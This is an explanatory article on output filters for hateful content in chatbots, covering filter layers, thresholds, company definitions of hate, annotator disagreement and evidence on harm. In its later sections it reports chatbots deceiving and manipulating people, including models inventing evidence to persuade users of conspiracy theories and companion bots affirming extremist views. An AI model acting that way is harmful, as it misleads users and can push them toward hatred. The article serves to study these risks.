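# Output filtering thresholds for hateful content in general-purpose language models

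## Output filters and the other layers that shape a chatbot's answers

An output filter is a separate program that checks a language model's answer and can block it before the user sees it. Companies that offer chatbots to the public run such filters alongside several other safeguards to keep hateful text, threats and sexual material from reaching users. Most filters give each answer a score for a category such as hate and act when the score reaches a cutoff.

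The language model behind the chatbot is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. It can then produce new text one token at a time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, such as drafting emails, explaining tax forms and writing jokes, so nobody can list its possible answers in advance.

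Language models trained on web pages also learn from hateful ones. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 3 million pages from three collections commonly used for training. It classed 0.2 to 0.3% of them as toxic hate and violence, meaning that they promote hatred or violence rather than just report on it. At 0.2%, a collection of a billion pages would contain two million such pages. The share of toxic pages was no lower in the two collections whose makers had already used keyword lists to remove offensive pages. The estimate is rough, because the method found only 61% of such pages in a small hand-labelled test.

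In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took the openings of sentences from web text and had five models continue each one 25 times. For about half of the harmless openings, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation. The study counted a continuation as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API, an automated rater that looks for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments. That category is much broader than hate. The models also had none of the later training that chatbots now get.

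### One request, six layers

Suppose a child using a homework app asks for a funny story about the family that just moved in next door. The request is not hateful, but the answer could still base its jokes on an ethnic stereotype. Six layers affect whether the child sees that answer.

The earliest layer is the selection of training data. It is the only layer that affects what the model initially learns from, and it is set with the least information about the eventual conversation. Removing hateful pages also has drawbacks. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which filtering was associated with fewer mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination, and in which models trained on filtered text were worse at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to the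 training data of small models. With 10% toxic data, toxicity on one test rose from 41 to 50 on a scale of 100. After the researchers applied a mild correction to the models' internal activity, the model trained with 4chan text fell to 16, while the one trained without it fell to 36. Beyond 10%, the benefit shrank. These models had about a billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, so it's hard to know how well the result applies to larger ones. Still, it suggests that purging the data is a poor substitute for the later layers.

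The next layer is trained refusal, the model's own learned tendency to decline a request without a separate filter. Developers instil it after the main training, using examples and ratings of good answers. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared raw models with versions given this kind of further training. On harmless prompts, the toxicity rate of one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 21.7% to 4.7%. On toxic prompts, it fell only from 99.5% to 79.3%. The paper defines its rate loosely, so the drops are more reliable than the levels. Current models do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, improved on an earlier model both in handling unsafe requests safely and in avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. Trained refusal draws on the whole conversation, and it lets the model fulfil part of a request, for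 example by writing a story but leaving out the stereotype. But it has no adjustable threshold, so the developer has to train the model again to change it.

The operator, the company that builds an app on top of the model, adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation. The homework app can use it to tell the model that its readers are twelve years old, a fact that was not in the training data. OpenAI's Chain of Command ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to settle conflicts between them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends using such prompts to constrain topic and tone, but claims only that this lowers the chance of undesired content. The model may still get things wrong, and nothing in the prompt checks its output.

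An input filter scores the user's message before the model begins its answer. It can block a bad request, but it can't check the answer itself. It would rightly allow the request for a funny story.

Unlike the earlier layers, the output filter can examine the answer itself. Many output filters are guard models, which are language models trained or instructed to classify text as allowed or not allowed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one family, trained on 1.19 million labelled samples. Such a guard takes in the dialogue and a written list of forbidden categories, and returns a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, the category of harm, and whether the answer was a refusal. A filter that receives only the answer, without the rest of the dialogue, may have trouble telling a quotation in a history lesson from an endorsement. Anderson points out in *Guardrails on Large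 Language Models, Part 4* that because the filter is separate from the model, an operator can quickly change the threshold or switch to a different classifier without retraining.

Account review is the last layer, and it looks for patterns across requests. Someone who requests forty slightly different stories mocking the same ethnic group may never trigger a filter that scores one answer at a time. OpenAI lets app builders attach a stable code to each end user, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole app. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email, then removes access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI currently aims its blocks on individual users at suspicious biology and chemistry requests, so this example shows how account review can work but is not evidence about how it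 handles hateful content. Review also happens after answers are delivered, so it cannot stop a child from reading the stories that prompted it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score is the number, usually from 0 to 1, that a filter gives a text for a category. The threshold, or cutoff, is the score at or above which the filter acts, so a lower threshold makes a stricter filter. Anderson, for example, sent OpenAI's moderation tool a question about how to poison someone slowly without their noticing. The tool returned 0.58 for violence and did not flag the question, so OpenAI's threshold was evidently higher than that. An operator with a cutoff of 0.5 would have stopped the same question.

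Filters make two kinds of error. A wrong block, or false positive, stops acceptable text, and a miss, or false negative, lets hateful text through. The table shows how a filter with a threshold of 0.5 handles 100 invented answers.

| | Blocked (0.5 or above) | Shown (below 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful answers | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Acceptable answers | 4 (wrong blocks) | 86 | 90 |
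| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of blocked texts that were hateful, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the filter blocked, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are hateful before filtering, here 10%.

The table's base rate of 10% is convenient for illustration but far too high to be realistic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found hateful content involving threats in 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. That figure covers only prompts and one severe kind of hate, so it doesn't measure the base rate for answers. If answers were hateful that rarely, though, 100,000 of them would include 17 hateful ones. With the error rates in the table, the filter would stop about 14 of those, along with some 4,400 acceptable answers. Recall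 would still be 80%, but precision would fall to about 0.3%. When hateful answers are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on how seldom the filter stops acceptable ones.

### Why the answer needs its own check

Checking only prompts would take less computation, but it would miss cases like the funny story. To test how often harmless openings lead to toxic text, Mendu and colleagues cut 10,376 web snippets at the point where the continuation was most likely to turn toxic, then had six raw models continue them. After entirely safe openings, about 10% of continuations were toxic in some category, and about 1% were toxic in the category of hate and violence. An input filter would have had no grounds to block any of those openings. The researchers chose snippets likely to provoke toxic output and used models without refusal training, so neither figure is an estimate for a finished chatbot.

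Abusive input can also produce harmless output. In *New feature*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes a tool that moderates readers' comments. Over several million runs, the tool has received every sort of abuse and only ever returned a single digit. A strict input filter would stop it from working without protecting anyone. The Qwen team found that public test sets differ more in how they classify prompts than in how they classify answers. The team suggests this is because some test-set makers let borderline prompts through, assuming the model will respond well, while others prefer to block them.

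OpenAI warns developers that output checks can flag a refusal if it discusses the harmful content. If a chatbot declines to write a racist joke and explains what is wrong with it, the reply may therefore score high for hate.

Chatbots usually stream an answer, displaying it while the model is still producing it, so a filter that needs the complete answer can't act until most of the text is already on the screen. OpenAI's inline scores, which a developer can request together with an answer, arrive only after the full output exists. The operator can hold the answer back until the scores arrive, which leaves the user with a blank screen, or stream it and retract it afterwards, when the user may have read it. As part of its account-level checks, OpenAI may delay the stream for a user who seems to be breaking its rules, and if the check fails, no text appears.

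Several research groups have tried to check an answer while the model is still writing it. One version of Qwen3Guard classifies each token as it arrives, with what its developers call a modest loss of accuracy compared with their whole-answer version. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that fragments carry too little meaning, which makes token-by-token verdicts unstable and wrong blocks frequent. Its own guard waits for each sentence to end, checks it while the model continues writing, and releases only sentences that pass. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) forecasts whether an answer will turn unsafe, and reports that its guard is among the strongest that work during generation. Each group evaluated its own system. Hateful content seems hard for all of these guards to judge, since a paragraph may quote an insult in its first sentence and condemn it in its third.

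### What follows a flag

When a filter flags an answer, the operator decides what the app does next. Blocking the answer is the bluntest choice, but the app can also replace it with a stock reply. When Anderson asked Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 her poisoning question, for example, a "sensitive topic filter" caught the question and the bot changed the subject. The app can also warn the user, send the exchange to a human reviewer, or show the answer and log the score for later. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The moderation step sometimes returns an error instead of scores, so operators also need a rule for whether the app then shows the unchecked answer or nothing.

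### From a separate filter to scores inside the answer

Most of the history can be traced through OpenAI's products. GPT-3 came with a content filter that developers had to call separately and that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. A reply in the forum thread *How does the content filter work?* described it as built to "err on the side of caution", and a developer in *Applying the content filter* quotes a requirement to use it against unsafe completions, possibly with exceptions. In August 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced the Moderation endpoint, a free service that classifies text sent by developers for hate and other categories. The model now behind it dates from September 2024 and also accepts images, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Other companies built their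 own filters. Microsoft grades content by severity, and Google's *Safety settings* describes block thresholds that developers can adjust. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that takes a written policy along with the text, so that an operator can rewrite the rules without retraining the model, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026) announced moderation scores in the same response as the generated answer; *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API* (2026) gives the date as 4 June. The change spares developers a second request, but the model still generates its answer as before, and the app still controls whether it is shown.

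## What counts as hateful or extremist text

A filter's score for hate depends on how its makers define hate, and companies define it differently. Their definitions all include text that attacks or demeans people because of a trait such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability, which company policies call protected traits.

Harassment can target someone for any reason or none, so it need not involve such a trait. It overlaps with hate when, say, a pupil taunts a classmate for being gay. Profanity is only vocabulary, so it can appear in every line of a football report that attacks nobody and be absent from a courteous essay arguing that an ethnic group is less than human.

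An opinion may offend people without demeaning them. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a request for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. Some religious readers would take offence, but OpenAI (2025) treats refusing as a mistake because the paragraph criticises a practice without condemning any religion or group.

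Extremist propaganda promotes a cause that relies on violence. It need not insult anyone, since a recruiter can write about brotherhood and purpose without mentioning an enemy. Incitement is a legal category whose limits vary by country. The US Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. German criminal law is much broader and can cover Holocaust denial. Much of what chatbot companies call hateful is therefore lawful in the United States, where the companies restrict it voluntarily.

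### Four companies' definitions

The table compares the filter categories of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft with Anthropic's usage policy as it stood in 2024. The filter categories describe kinds of text, but the usage policy forbids acts because it governs what customers may do with Anthropic's models.

| | Protected traits | What makes it hateful | Attacks unrelated to those traits |
|---|---|---|---|
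| OpenAI | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability, caste | Expresses, incites or promotes hate | Harassment, a separate category |
| Google | "Certain attributes", with no list | Promotes violence or incites hatred | Harassment, a separate category |
| Microsoft | Open list that includes personal appearance and body size | Attacks, or uses discriminatory language | Same category as hate |
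| Anthropic (2024) | Open list | The customer incites or promotes hateful behaviour or discrimination | Separate rules |

OpenAI also has a category called hate/threatening, for hateful text that includes violence or serious harm towards the group. OpenAI only counts text as hateful if it targets a group defined by a trait on its list. The list omits age, and the documentation gives chess players as an example of a group it doesn't cover. Microsoft doesn't name age either, but its example of medium-severity hate is a claim that old people should not be hired and belong in nursing homes. Under OpenAI's wording, the same claim is harassment. If both filters follow their definitions, an operator who blocks hate but allows harassment would block the claim with Microsoft's filter and show it with OpenAI's.

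The companies also differ on whether a text has to endorse hatred. Google's wording requires the text to promote or incite something, so a contemptuous remark that urges nothing arguably falls outside it. OpenAI's wording covers such a remark because it includes the word "expresses". Microsoft grades text as safe, low, medium or high, and requires no endorsement at the low level. A slur quoted directly in a dictionary or research paper counts as low, and so does limited hate speech in a novel or game. Endorsement does matter at the high level, which includes glorifying Nazi symbols unless the setting is historical, educational or artistic.

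The gap between Microsoft and OpenAI is wider for extremism. Microsoft handles terrorism mostly under violence, where a historical reference to the Holocaust counts as medium severity even if it endorses nothing, and information about a terrorist group's leaders and members counts as high. OpenAI's Model Spec bans only content that "praises, endorses, or aids" extremist agendas that promote violence, and its example of a good answer to a question about ISIS is a short factual history of the group. If that answer also named the group's leaders, it would still comply with OpenAI's rule, but Microsoft could rate it high.

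### Using hateful words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, which means referring to the word itself. A man who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses the slur, and the neighbour mentions it when telling the police what he shouted.

People who argue against hate often have to mention it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech, but Teaching the Distinction Helps* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that even recent language models confused mentioning hate with expressing it, so they classed some posts that quoted hate to oppose it as hateful. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors.

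Quoting a slur doesn't make it harmless. The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue in *Slurring Words* (2013) that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that quoting one still breaks the prohibition. Microsoft's choice to grade a quoted slur as low severity rather than safe fits that view. People can also use slurs without endorsing them, as when an actor playing a Klansman uses the words without asserting anything. A filter that could spot every quotation would therefore still have to work out the speaker's attitude.

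### The Model Spec's own cases

The cases below come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since revised. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm. The revision also added a part on weighing context carefully, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The red lines, which include a ban on facilitating terrorism and persecution, did not change.

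If a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS, the model should decline, but it can explain how such pamphlets persuade readers, for example with promises of belonging and pressure to act quickly. OpenAI counts writing the pamphlet as a violation even if the model adds a disclaimer that it does not share these views. The deciding factor is that the text is recruitment material, which a filter can detect from the output.

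A related case is much harder for a filter. A user has been considering joining ISIS, and the model responds with a dry account of the stages by which people join. That is a bad answer for this user, but the same account could be a good answer for a criminology student, and only the user's message distinguishes the two cases.

A user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of the harm. The good answer and the bad answer both quote the same antisemitic line from the 1930s. The good one labels it as extremist propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, while the bad one says only that the slogan was common at the time. The critical framing determines which answer is acceptable, so a filter has to evaluate the whole answer and must not count a date and a source as criticism.

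Two users want an advertisement for a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn. One specifies no white people and the other no parents. The model should write the first advertisement without the racial exclusion and the second as requested, because race is on the list of protected traits and being a parent is not. Both requests name the excluded group, but neither advertisement insults anyone, so a filter trained mainly on abusive text may score both near zero. The list is also open to dispute. The US Fair Housing Act protects families with children, although a federal appeals court held in 2012 that the act does not govern the choice of a roommate.

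A short, balding computer science professor asks the model to make fun of him. The model should comply, with jokes about his height and hairline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rule against abuse is a default, which a user's request can generally override. The rule against hate is a fixed limit, so the professor could not get a roast that demeaned his religion. The jokes about his height and hairline are acceptable because he asked for them, he is the target, and neither trait is on OpenAI's list. A filter that processes only the output can check the traits, but not whether he asked for the jokes or is their target. Under Microsoft's definition, which includes personal appearance, the same jokes could count as hate.

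OpenAI allows its models to translate, summarise or correct text that the user has pasted in, even if they would not be allowed to write that text themselves. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a German translation of an English question about where to get cannabis. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, that many other tools could translate it, and that content moderators, among others, have legitimate reasons to ask. The model must not add disallowed material of its own or fetch the text from a link. Under these rules, a moderator could presumably get a hateful leaflet translated. Because the permission depends on where the text came from, a filter that checks only the output cannot distinguish the translation from new propaganda.

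### Harder cases

Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases. The Brooklyn advertisements are more instructive, but the pamphlet is an obvious case for refusal. The right response to the following requests is less obvious.

Suppose a novelist wants a speech for a fascist politician that is persuasive enough for the reader to understand why the crowd cheers. It matters whether the speech stays inside the story. If the output includes the hall, the heckler and the narrator's disgust, a filter can recognise it as fiction. If the novelist asks for the speech alone, the output is working propaganda. The October 2025 Model Spec gives little guidance on this case. Its hate rule allows for critical, analytical and educational contexts, while its rule on erotica and gore also names artistic ones. A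 strict reading would therefore give the novelist less latitude than a horror writer, though OpenAI may simply not have repeated the word "artistic".

Some members of a group use a slur for that group among themselves as a sign of solidarity. When a user asks a chatbot for help with a poem that does this, whether the poem is hateful depends on the user's identity and attitude. The output may contain clues, such as a first-person "we", but anyone can write "we". The chatbot belongs to no such group, so the slur counts as reclaimed only if the user, rather than the chatbot, is treated as the speaker.

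A joke about one's own group raises the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a woman asks a model for a joke about her Italian family's shouting to use in a wedding toast. It matters that she is Italian, that the guests know her, and that the joke is affectionate. A filter can judge to some extent whether the joke is affectionate, but neither the filter nor the model can check her ancestry. The joke might also reach people who know nothing about the wedding.

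Whether a statistical claim counts as hateful, such as a claim that one group has a higher conviction rate than another, depends mainly on whether the figure is true and what the writer infers from it. Microsoft lists official statistics among the safe contexts and rates stereotypes as low severity. A filter can detect when a text moves from a rate to a claim about a group's nature. It usually can't tell whether the figure is true, so an invented figure in a neutral tone may pass more easily than a true one in an angry tone. A true figure can also do harm when a writer picks it to make a group look dangerous and leaves out the obvious explanations.

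Developers of hate speech filters need hateful examples to train on. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups for this purpose. Such work differs from abuse in how people will use the text, which can't be determined from the output because a list of insults for a classifier can be identical to one for a harassment campaign. OpenAI makes no "good cause" exception. The model may label hateful text that a researcher supplies, but it should not generate new disallowed material, even for research that seems legitimate. This rule prevents some useful work, but it doesn't depend on believing the user. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or what will happen to the text later, and a filter without access to the conversation has even less.

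### Disagreement among annotators

Filters are trained and tested on examples that people have labelled, and the labellers often disagree. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected about 25,000 tweets containing words from a list of hateful terms and had at least three people label each one. The labellers were given a definition of hate speech and told that an offensive word alone did not make a tweet hateful. A majority chose "hate speech" for 5% of the tweets, but the choice was unanimous for only 1.3% of all tweets, so at least one labeller disagreed with the majority on roughly three-quarters of the tweets counted as hate speech.

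*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2016) tested whether clearer instructions make annotators agree more, using German tweets about refugees. One group of internet users saw a definition of hate speech and another did not. The definition shifted people's answers somewhat towards its own wording but did not make them agree more. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from about 0.18 to 0.29. A short definition is a weak test of clearer instructions, and trained annotators with a long rulebook should agree more. However, part of that agreement would come from their being told whose view to adopt.

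Judgments of toxicity vary with people's identities, experiences and beliefs. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random online comment toxic. These groups may only have been stricter, ranking the comments in a similar order to everyone else. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. These annotators ranked the posts differently rather than being stricter or more lenient overall.

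Some researchers no longer rely on a single yes-or-no label. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Interval Variables via Faceted Rasch Measurement and Multitask Deep Learning*, built a continuous scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. About 11,000 US workers labelled 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit by answering ten questions about each one. One question was whether the comment was hate speech, and the other nine were narrower, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanised its target or called for violence.

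A statistical model then combined the answers to estimate each comment's hatefulness, each question's difficulty (how hateful a comment had to be to get a "yes"), and each annotator's leniency. In simplified form, the log-odds of a "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of a "no") equal the comment's hatefulness minus the question's difficulty minus the annotator's leniency. For a comment with a hatefulness of 1 and a question with a difficulty of 0, a strict annotator with a leniency of −1 says "yes" 88% of the time, while a lenient one at +1 does so 50% of the time. Because the model includes leniency, it can account for that gap and still give the comment one score.

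This helps when annotators differ in strictness, and it separates mild contempt from calls for murder, which a yes-or-no label lumps together. But a single leniency figure for each annotator cannot correct for the pattern that Sap and colleagues found, in which annotators were lenient about some posts and strict about others. A filter that uses the scale also still needs a cutoff. The notes to the published data suggest that scores above 0.5 are approximately hate speech and that those from −1 to 0.5 are neutral or ambiguous.

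Commercial filters seem to have the same difficulty. OpenAI reports that its filter scored 0.95 for sexual content and 0.79 for hate on one test set, using a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Rarer categories tend to score lower on this measure, so disputed labels may explain only part of the gap. Choosing a better threshold would not close the gap, because the measure already covers every threshold.

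Moving a threshold changes how many texts a filter blocks, but not how the filter ranks them. Suppose a filter gives a score of 0.6 to a dictionary entry for a slur and 0.4 to a rental advertisement that excludes white tenants. A company that follows the Model Spec would want to show the entry and block the advertisement. A cutoff of 0.5 does the opposite, 0.3 blocks both, and 0.7 blocks neither. The company would have to change the filter's definition of hateful text, by retraining the filter or by giving a guard model a different written policy. People have to agree on which text is worse before they can settle how strict to be by moving the cutoff.

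## Does filtering machine-written hate prevent harm?

The usual argument for filtering hateful answers is that they hurt people. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Without a filter, a chatbot will write persuasive or abusive hateful text, sometimes on request and sometimes unprompted.
2. Such text harms its targets, its readers or third parties.
3. The chatbot adds harm beyond what people can already write or find for themselves.
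4. Filtering a mass-market product removes enough of this added harm to be worthwhile.

There is good evidence that some chatbots will write hateful text, and fairly good evidence that such text harms people. Researchers know much less about how much harm chatbots add, or how much of that harm a filter prevents.

The harm can reach people by three routes. A chatbot may insult a user in a private conversation or draw them towards extremism. A user may ask for hateful material in order to spread it. An automated account may post a model's text publicly before anyone has read it. The argument's premises may not hold for every route, and the argument is strongest where people never asked for hateful text.

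### Will chatbots write hateful text?

Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse raised the worry in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Their paper, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 imitated extremist writing much better than its predecessor did. GPT-3 had no refusal training at the time, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mostly for misleading political content and malware, but once customers had access, it also had to deal with misuse it had planned for less, such as role-playing racist fantasies.

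Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested ten chatbots in 180 conversations involving antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Analysts from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, played users who were curious about extremist ideas, already convinced of them, or looking for a way to act on them. Two analysts rated each of the 1,800 answers for risk on a scale from 1 to 5. Arya, the chatbot of the fringe social network Gab, gave high-risk answers 162 times out of 180. The nine mainstream chatbots did so in about one answer in 30. Chatbots marketed as companions did worse than general-purpose ones. The companion chatbot Nomi mainly affirmed the user's framing without challenging it in 49% of its answers, compared with 3 to 7% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok.

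Neither result shows what a mainstream model would write without its filter. The mainstream chatbots had their normal safeguards on, so the one answer in 30 is what got past those safeguards. Arya is a poor substitute for an unfiltered mainstream model because such a model would still have its trained refusals.

Some models will argue for falsehoods if the operator tells them to, even with their usual safeguards in place. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed four leading models to persuade people of conspiracy theories and allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21%, and usually argued against the theory instead. The participants chose the theories, which included a cover-up at Area 51, so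 the models might have refused more often if all the theories had been hateful.

Models also produce stereotypes that nobody requested. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) describes how Israeli researchers asked ChatGPT for short biographies to go with 126 typically Jewish names and 126 others, then removed the names and all references to religion. A different model still rated the characters who had been given Jewish names as more competent and dominant but less warm, and human readers in the United States gave similar ratings. This bias emerged from comparing hundreds of biographies, so a filter that scores one answer at a time would probably find nothing to block.

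The premise is therefore true of some products and some requests. The best objection to it is that the models in the leading products have already been trained to refuse to write much of what a filter would block.

### Does such text hurt anyone?

Most of the evidence on insults concerns text written by people. *Beyond bytes* (Imperato and Mancini, 2025) combined earlier studies and found that people who experience or witness online discrimination tend to have poorer mental health. Mad in America's *Hate Goes Viral* describes another review, led by Pablo Madriaza, of 55 studies of hate in online and traditional media. In experiments, exposure to hate made people's attitudes more negative by about 0.4 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.8.

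The mental-health findings are only associations, and part of the link may exist because unhappy people spend more time where the abuse is. It's also unclear how well the findings apply to chatbots, since an insult from a program may hurt less because nobody means it, or more because the user trusted the program.

The evidence on persuasion is more direct. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. In one experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive as that version in both directions, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points.

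The false beliefs were easy to correct, at least on the same day. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. People who had been persuaded of a theory were also reluctant to spread it. Arguments for a theory raised the share of people who would post in support of it by at most 9 percentage points, which could be chance, while arguments against it cut that share by 24 points. None of the experiments measured hatred or violence, and most people who come to suspect a cover-up at Area 51 will never harm anyone.

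Individual cases suggest that private conversations with chatbots may contribute to violence. Dukić and colleagues cite the man who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II after long conversations with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. The chatbot affirmed his beliefs but did not explicitly advocate terrorism, and what he would have done without it is unknown.

Chatbots can also reduce prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) tested this on 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Some discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it, while a control group discussed working from home. Belief fell by 13 points more in the debunking group, a drop of 16%, and about half of the effect remained a month later. Attitudes to Jews did not change on average,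 but improved by 7 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 people who had started out unfavourable. Talking to a chatbot about a hateful idea can therefore do good or harm, depending on what the chatbot argues.

Hateful text that reaches the public may also lead to violence offline. Madriaza's review found a moderate association between exposure to hate and violent behaviour, but it came from only two studies, and the review found no direct effect on hate crimes. Better causal evidence comes from Germany, where a law known as NetzDG fines social media platforms that fail to remove hateful posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts became less hateful after the law. Anti-refugee hate crimes also fell, by an additional 1% for each standard deviation of a town's exposure to far-right social media.

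Comparing places with different exposure helps separate the law's effect from national trends, although something else may have changed in the more exposed places at the same time. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) concludes that hateful activity online affects behaviour and doesn't just reflect existing tensions. Müller and Schwarz also worked on the NetzDG study, so this is not independent support. Still, it's reasonable to believe that public hate does some harm to third parties, and machine-written posts would presumably do the same if people read them.

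### Would people get hateful text anyway?

Marginal risk is the harm a technology causes beyond what people could do without it. For hateful text, there are strong reasons to think this risk is small.

Hateful text is easy to produce. An insult takes no skill, and a propagandist can reuse a good slogan indefinitely. The web already contains more hateful text than anyone could read, so propagandists are more likely to lack willing readers than text. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out that most propaganda fails, that many people who see extremist content reject it, and that exposure rarely leads to violence by itself.

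Anyone who gets a refusal from a mainstream chatbot can also turn to another model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which has no output filter unless the person running it adds one. According to CSIS, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026. Many are probably variants of the same few originals, but a propagandist needs only one that works. People who don't want to run a model themselves can use the chatbot Arya.

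Evidence that models are persuasive strengthens this objection. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes an experiment that compared six articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns with articles by GPT-3 on the same topics. American readers found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as the real propaganda. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and much better models are now free to download. If a model that old could nearly match real propaganda, keeping propagandists away from the newest models gains little.

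One reply from defenders of filtering is that models let a small group write far more. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports on a Russian-backed site that published much more with AI tools and remained as persuasive as before. But extra text makes a difference only if people read it. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* collected 307 antisemitic posts made with AI, which together had over 30 million views, or nearly 100,000 each on average. At that reach, a few popular posts matter more than thousands of obscure ones. The collection isn't a random sample, and 79% of the posts were on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, where a text filter would often be irrelevant. Volume probably matters more in harassment, because each new message can hurt the same person again.

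Another reply is that models can tailor an argument to one reader. In the study by Rabb and colleagues, 60% of the claims that people gave in support of the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory came from one participant each, so no standard leaflet could have answered them all. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,193 Americans, on why such conversations work. A single tailored message reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as a whole dialogue. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments. Few people know enough to rebut, or defend, whichever theory a stranger brings up, so tailoring gives models a real advantage over human propagandists. However, the experiments included no generic message for comparison, so they can't show how much the tailoring contributed,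 and an open-weight model can tailor its arguments too.

Translation is the most practical benefit of language models for extremist groups. CSIS notes that these groups used to need translators and now need only a model. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, lists translation among extremists' main uses of AI, along with propaganda and, more recently, planning attacks. But translation is an awkward argument for an output filter, because a filter that blocked every translation of a hateful text would be stricter than OpenAI's October 2025 rules.

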